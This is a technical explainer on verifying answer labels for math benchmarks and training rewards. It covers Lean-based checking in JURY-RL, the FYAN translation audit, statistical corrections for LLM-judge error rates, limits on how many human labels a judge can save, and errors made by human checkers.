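*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to reward a model in training without reference answers. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the majority answer becomes the candidate. A second model translates the problem and candidate answer into Lean, making up to eight attempts. A third model, QwQ-32B, picks a translation it judges faithful, and a fourth makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, every solution with the candidate answer earns a reward. If no proof is accepted, a fallback rule slightly penalises the candidate answer and redistributes small rewards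 among the other solutions.

This pipeline had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 88.0% when measured against reference answers, compared with 75.9% and 96.1% for a 72-billion-parameter model judge. It avoids false accepts better than the judge, but not as well as the rule-based answer checkers in Gupta and Joshi's survey, which had a precision of at least 99%. When a builder has a simple, trustworthy reference answer, comparing answers is more accurate and takes less compute.

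Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute the wrong acceptances mainly to translation. That fits their test of QwQ-32B on MATH-500, in which 12.3% of the translations the model approved were unfaithful. Some answers marked wrong may also have been correct but written in a different form from the reference.

The published figures also imply a false-accept rate. Early in the training of Qwen2.5-7B, the majority answer was right on 50.9% of problems, and the pipeline accepted 53.0% of the majority answers. At 84.5% precision, about 8% of problems had a wrong majority answer with an accepted proof, or about a sixth of all wrong majority answers. By the last checkpoint, the majority was right on 67.9% of problems and the pipeline accepted 70.7%. If precision stayed the same, about a third of the remaining wrong answers had accepted proofs, which suggests that training mostly removed errors the pipeline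 could already catch.

### Results against training on reference answers

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics test sets, calculated from the published scores.

| Model trained | Reference answers | JURY-RL | Model judge | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.7% | 39.1% | 37.3% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.0% | 32.8% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.4% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 43.1% |

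JURY-RL beats the other two methods and seems to perform about as well as training on reference answers. In a separate comparison in the paper, it scores 1.5 to 2.3 points higher than training on reference answers for all three models, but for Qwen2.5-7B its average over repeated samples is 1.5 points lower.

The fallback rule accounts for part of this result. In another test, Chen, Fu and colleagues gave no reward when the proof failed. Averaged over all nine test sets, which include programming and general knowledge, this version beat majority voting by 0.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, but trailed it by 0.3 for Llama. Adding the fallback rule gained a further 1.9, 0.7 and 1.2 points respectively. The rule therefore contributed more than the proofs for the two smaller models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama. Benchmark builders can't use the fallback rule, because it provides a training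 signal, not a label.

### Where shared errors come back in

If the translation is faithful, Lean rules out a wrong answer from an algebra mistake that every model makes, because no proof of that answer exists. Lean can still accept an answer based on a shared misreading of the problem. For example, a misreading might make 1/3 win the vote on the seating problem. If the translator and checker share that misreading, the translator writes 16/(64 − 16) = 1/3, the checker approves the translation, and the kernel accepts the proof.

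Two features of JURY-RL could make this more likely. The translator is given the candidate answer, which may bias it towards a reading that makes the answer true. QwQ-32B also belongs to the same family as two of the three models in training. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) describes a stricter check, in which QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B must both approve a translation, but these models also come from one family. A builder could have a model from another family translate the question before any answer is known, and then insert each candidate answer into the same statement.

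Repeated attempts increase the risk that an unfaithful translation passes. If a checker passes 20% of unfaithful translations and a translator makes eight independent unfaithful attempts, there is an 83% chance that at least one passes. *FormaRL* (2025) reports a similar effect with eight attempts per problem, where its consistency check rejected only 52.31% of wrong translations on miniF2F and 16.25% on ProofNet.

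### Three verdicts on one translation

In *FYAN*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried to check translations more systematically. Their system, Fyan, splits the problem and the Lean statement into objects, assumptions and claims. A language model matches the parts and classifies each difference, and fixed rules turn the classifications into grades from 0 to 3. The system accepts a translation only if its lowest grade is at least 2.

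They compared this audit with asking the same model a single question, using 300 of the statements that experts had labelled for *ReForm*. The table shows four statements on which the verdicts differed. The first comes from a separate development set.

| Problem | Lean version | Model judge | Experts | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of an arithmetic series | A missing bracket leaves part of each term outside the sum | Accept | Reject | Reject |
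| An equation with a positive fraction a | Also allows a to be zero or negative | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Square roots of normal operators | Adds the assumption of finite dimension | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Intersection of two normal subgroups | Uses Lean's standard notation | Accept | Accept | Reject |

Only the first case is a clear mistake by the judge. In the second, the Lean version makes a broader claim, so proving it would also prove the original. The third depends on whether a translator may use an assumption that the source textbook makes throughout. The fourth is a false alarm by the audit.

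The experts had labeled 150 translations wrong and 150 right. The audit rejected 131 of those labeled wrong, and the judge rejected 123. But the audit also rejected 39 of those labeled right, compared with 8 for the judge. By the experts' labels, 14.6% of the translations the audit accepted were wrong, compared with 16.0% for the judge. A builder who used the audit instead of the judge would therefore get fewer statements, with only a slightly lower error rate.

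Zhao, Zou and colleagues then rechecked all 300 labels under a stricter rule that a translation must restate the text with only obvious changes. Claude Opus 5.5 screened the statements, and the researchers confirmed each verdict. The recheck overturned 56 of the 150 "right" labels and none of the "wrong" ones. The audit had been less accurate than the judge under the original labels (80.7% to 88.3%) but was more accurate under the new ones (81.3% to 75.0%).

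The reversal is partly a matter of definition, because the audit applies the new rule. Of the 56 overturned translations, 36 are equivalent to the original by some argument, so a proof of one of them still gives the right label. Another 12 depend on an unstated assumption or reading, and 8 are not equivalent, including an empty statement about permutations that the experts had approved. For labelling answers, the experts' error rate on the translations they approved is therefore between 5% and 13%, well below the 37% implied by the stricter rule.

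The audit also misses some errors. It accepted a statement about ideals, a type of subset of a ring, where the source meant two-sided ideals. Lean's term also covers left ideals, for which the claim is false. The audit's record contained the definition, but nothing required comparing it with the source.

### What Lean can label, and at what cost

Lean suits problems that can be stated exactly in terms its library already defines, which include much of school algebra, number theory and undergraduate mathematics. Even in these areas, Chen, Fu and colleagues' translator produced valid Lean code for 97.1% of miniF2F problems, 71.5% of ProofNet problems and 66.7% of problems from the 2025 AIME contest, and valid code may still misstate the problem. Provers also fail to find some proofs. Given formal statements of 143 theorems from theoretical computer science, Fyan proved 86. Stronger provers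 would prove more of them but wouldn't correct a bad translation. Lean doesn't suit questions that call for an estimate or whose answers rest on measurements, unless someone first states the relevant facts as assumptions.

JURY-RL's proof also certifies only the final answer. The prover generates its own proof without using the sampled solutions, so a solution that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s still counts as correct. Labelling the reasoning would require translating each solution into Lean step by step, and each step could introduce an error. The alternative is for people or LLM judges to grade the solutions as written.

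Checking takes a moderate amount of computation. Checking 128 new majority answers added about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise took 100, compared with 80 seconds for the model judge. A benchmark builder has to do this only once. Fyan's audit costs about 0.15 yuan (roughly two US cents) per statement, about 20 times the price of asking the same model a single question.

Reviewing translations by hand is likely to take more work. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether models could reduce that work by flagging six types of error in 92 problems. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct, so a reviewer would dismiss about three false alarms for every real error.

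## Estimating label error from a sample checked by people

When people can't review every label, a benchmark builder can have them check a sample, measure how often the judge errs on it, and use that error rate to correct the judge's totals for the rest. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) gives a formula for this correction. The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

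Let q₁ be the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong responses that it rejects. If a share θ of a model's responses is correct, the judge accepts a share

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

The first term counts correct responses the judge accepts, and the second counts its false accepts. Solving for θ gives the corrected accuracy:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

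Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 1,000 responses, with q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.80. The corrected accuracy is 0.50/0.75, or 66.7%. At that accuracy, the judge would accept 633 of the 667 correct responses and 67 of the 333 wrong ones, for a total of 700.

The raw score is too high here, but it would be too low for a model whose true accuracy is above 80%, because this judge's false rejects would then outnumber its false accepts. At 80% the two kinds of error cancel. The judge therefore makes models look more alike than they are. A true gap of 10 points between two models appears as a gap of 10J points, or 7.5 in this case, where J is the denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1. This is the same J that measured how much a noisy reward favours correct solutions in training.

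### Uncertainty in the judge's error rates

The correction adds uncertainty because q₀ and q₁ are themselves estimates. If the builder has n verdicts on unchecked responses, and people have checked m₁ correct and m₀ wrong responses in a separate sample, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

Only the first term shrinks as the judge grades more responses. Dividing by J² magnifies all three terms, so the interval is very wide when the judge barely distinguishes correct responses from incorrect ones.

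In the example, a random sample of 200 checked responses would contain about 133 correct and 67 wrong. The corrected accuracy is 66.7%, with a 95% margin of error of about 6.6 points. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would be 70% plus or minus 2.8 points, which excludes the true value. Even unlimited verdicts from the judge would reduce the corrected margin only to 5.4 points.

The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of error of 6.5 points, so the corrected estimate with 1,000 judge verdicts is no more precise than the human sample. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbot responses. None was accurate enough for the correction to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone, even with unlimited verdicts. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

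### When the judge's errors depend on the model

Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the share of correct responses differs between the checked sample and the set being graded. But the judge must have the same q₀ and q₁ on both, and shared errors break that condition.

Suppose the judge in the example makes many of the same mistakes as one model and catches only 60% of that model's wrong responses. A raw score of 70% then corresponds to (0.70 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 54.5%. A builder who used the 80% rate measured on another model would report 66.7%, about 12 points too high.

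Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the general size of this error. If Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the model's own rates minus the borrowed ones, and J comes from the borrowed rates, then

bias = [θΔq₁ − (1 − θ)Δq₀] / J.

In the example this is 0.455 × 0.20 / 0.75, or 12 points. Borrowed rates also can't correct a wrong ranking. If two models share the same q₀ and q₁, the correction divides the gap between their raw scores by J, which makes the gap larger but leaves the order unchanged.

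Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro questions answered by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Judges saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed. Fiedler used the answer key in place of human labels on a random third of the questions and tested on the other two thirds. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

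| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with Qwen's rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

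In biology, the shared correction made an already wrong result much worse. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but 74.6% of Gemma 3's. This gap comes from correct responses that the judge rejected, so its error rates can differ between models even without shared mistakes. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct responses, which suggests that the cause lies in the responses. Some may have reached the right letter with too little reasoning to satisfy either judge.

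In mathematics, a test for a difference in J between the two models was inconclusive, yet the shared correction still gave the wrong model a confident lead. A non-significant difference therefore doesn't justify using the same rates for both models.

Prediction-powered inference, in the last row, starts from the share of correct responses in the checked sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's acceptance rate on the unchecked responses and its rate in the sample. If the judge is weak, the fraction is close to zero and the estimate relies on the checked labels. This explains the narrower intervals and probably also the overestimate in biology, where Gemma seems to have done better by chance on the labelled third than on the rest.

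### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such method can gain. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels on one model's responses. Even with unlimited verdicts, no unbiased method can multiply the effective size of the human-labeled sample by more than 1/(1 − ρ²). Their main theorem states that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's responses are, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The effective sample size can then at most double, so using the judge saves at most half of the human labels.

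Suppose a model is right on 90% of problems and the judge's verdicts are also 90% accurate. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects all the wrong responses and an equal number of correct ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 180 human labels alone.

The theorem assumes yes-or-no labels, a random sample and a method that ignores the content of the questions. It doesn't apply when judging is easier than solving, as it often is for a judge that can see a reliable reference answer. For prediction-powered inference, Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that are more accurate than the model they grade. With this method, a judge that errs half as often as the model can increase the effective number of labels at most fourfold. In their experiments, the gain was mostly less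 than twofold. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts exceeded a twofold gain only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

The correction formula has a tighter limit. With a random sample and unlimited verdicts, its variance makes each human label worth ρ²/(1 − ρ²) labels, one less than with the best method. In the running example ρ² is 0.60, so each label is worth 2.5 with the best method and 1.5 with the formula. When ρ² is 0.5 or less, the formula never beats the human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice for a builder with a fresh random sample. The formula is more useful when the checked sample has a different mix of right and wrong responses and the judge's rates have been shown to carry over.

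### Rankings without true labels

Some builders only want to know which model is better. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, studied when models can be ranked from a judge's verdicts without any true labels. For right-or-wrong grading, one judge is enough if it has the same error rates for every model and accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones. The raw score is then θJ + (1 − q₀), which rises with θ, so ranking models by raw score gives the true ranking. If judges treat only their own responses differently, two judges and at least four models are enough. In both cases, the models' actual accuracies generally remain unknown.

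With three or more grades, even unlimited data may not show which model ranks higher. Suppose wrong, partial and complete solutions earn 0, 1 and 2 points, and the judge grades 100 solutions from each of two models.

| | Judged wrong | Judged partial | Judged complete | Points if the judge is perfect | Points if it marks a fifth of partial solutions complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 | 85 |
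| Model B | 44 | 16 | 40 | 96 | 92 |

The same verdicts put A ahead under one assumption about the judge and B ahead under the other. Someone has to check solutions to find out which assumption holds.

Shared errors can reverse the ranking even with two grades. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two models also get those right. Model A gets half of the remaining questions right, for a total of 90%, and model B gets three quarters of them right, for 95%. Graded against the judge's answers, A scores 90% and B only 85%, because a model is marked wrong whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge always reverses the order of models that are right whenever the judge is. Vossler and colleagues exclude judges from grading their own model family, but that wouldn't have prevented the biology result, where Mistral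 Large ranked the two models in the wrong order despite belonging to neither model's family.

### Checking agreed and disputed labels

The builder of a preference benchmark needs to know the share of "better" responses that are wrong and the share of "worse" responses that are correct. Checking a separate sample from each group gives these shares without a correction formula. But a builder who samples equal numbers of accepted and rejected responses can't calculate q₀ and q₁ from the pooled counts alone. In the running example, 100 checks of each would give a q₁ of about 0.89 instead of 0.95, because the sample overrepresents rejected responses. Weighting each group by its true size corrects this.

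Adding a second labeller helps people choose which labels to check. Suppose an answer checker and a judge both label the same 1,000 responses and disagree on 100. People check all 100 disputed labels and a random 150 of the 900 agreed ones. The table counts errors in the answer checker's labels.

| | Labels | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
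| Agreed | 900 | 150 | 3 | 18 (4 to 52) |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 43 | 58 (44 to 92) |

A builder who checked only the labels on which the answer checker and the judge disagreed, as in the Omni-MATH audit, would fix 40 labels and miss about 18. The checker and the judge both made those 18 errors, so they are the ones most likely to reward a model for making the same mistake. People still need to check unanimous labels, since Kohli's nine judges were sometimes all wrong together.

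A random sample of 250 labels from the whole set would contain only about 15 errors and give an overall error rate with a margin of 2.9 percentage points. The split sample contains 43 errors and has a margin of about 2 points.

If the 150 agreed labels contain no errors, the true error rate e may still be above zero. The chance of finding no errors is (1 − e)¹⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when e is 1.98%. The builder can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 2% of the agreed labels are wrong, or 18 of the 900. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives approximately the same bound. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 checks without errors, and 50 such checks only lower it to about 6%.

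The bound applies only to the mix of responses the sample came from. A builder who adds solutions from a new generator should draw a new sample from them, because a stronger generator's errors are harder to catch. If the budget doesn't allow 150 checks for every generator, the builder should prioritize generators related to the judge and those that supply many of the "better" responses.

### Errors by the human checkers

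All these estimates treat the human verdict as correct. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) tested that assumption by having 20 graduate students compare pairs of responses to 50 questions. Two people judged each pair, seeing the responses in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of pairs written by models of very different ability, and on 33.2% of pairs written by one strong model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging a larger set of such pairs in both orders, contradicted itself on 7.2% of the first kind and 25.0% of the second.

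The comparison favours the model because it measures a judge's agreement with itself but people's agreement with each other. The pairs also covered many kinds of requests, and two people can reasonably disagree about which of two good responses is better. The result is a strong reason for caution about human preferences, but weaker evidence about checking whether a mathematical answer is right.

In mathematics, people may still grade better than LLM judges. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tests LLM judges on solutions written by people and reports that the judges' marks deviated substantially more than those of human graders using the same standard. Gemini 3 Pro's mark was off by at least two points in 64 cases, and in 20 of these the model was too lenient about a gap in the logic.

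When few labels are wrong, even a modest human error rate can make the estimated label error much too high. Two people who each err independently on 8% of yes-or-no questions would disagree about 15% of the time, close to the figure for the easier pairs. If one of them checked 150 labels, of which three were wrong, they would flag about 15, mostly by mistake. The builder would then estimate an error rate of nearly 10% instead of 2%. If a second person independently reviewed the flagged labels and the builder counted only those that both rejected, the estimate would fall to 2.3%.

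Reviewing flagged labels a second time doesn't catch errors the first person missed. If checkers miss half of the wrong labels, finding no errors in 150 labels only shows that the error rate is below about 4%. Builders can estimate how many errors checkers miss by mixing in some labels known to be wrong, or by having two people check part of the unflagged sample. Checkers should solve the problem before they see the label or the judge's explanation, so they are less likely to repeat a mistake in either.

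The students took an average of 7.3 minutes per comparison on the easier pairs and 10.4 minutes on the harder ones. At that pace, the 250 checks in the example would take 30 to 43 hours, not counting any second reviews. Olympiad problems would take longer and need more skilled checkers. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit also applies to human graders, so if crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they grade, their labels can replace at most half of the expert labels.
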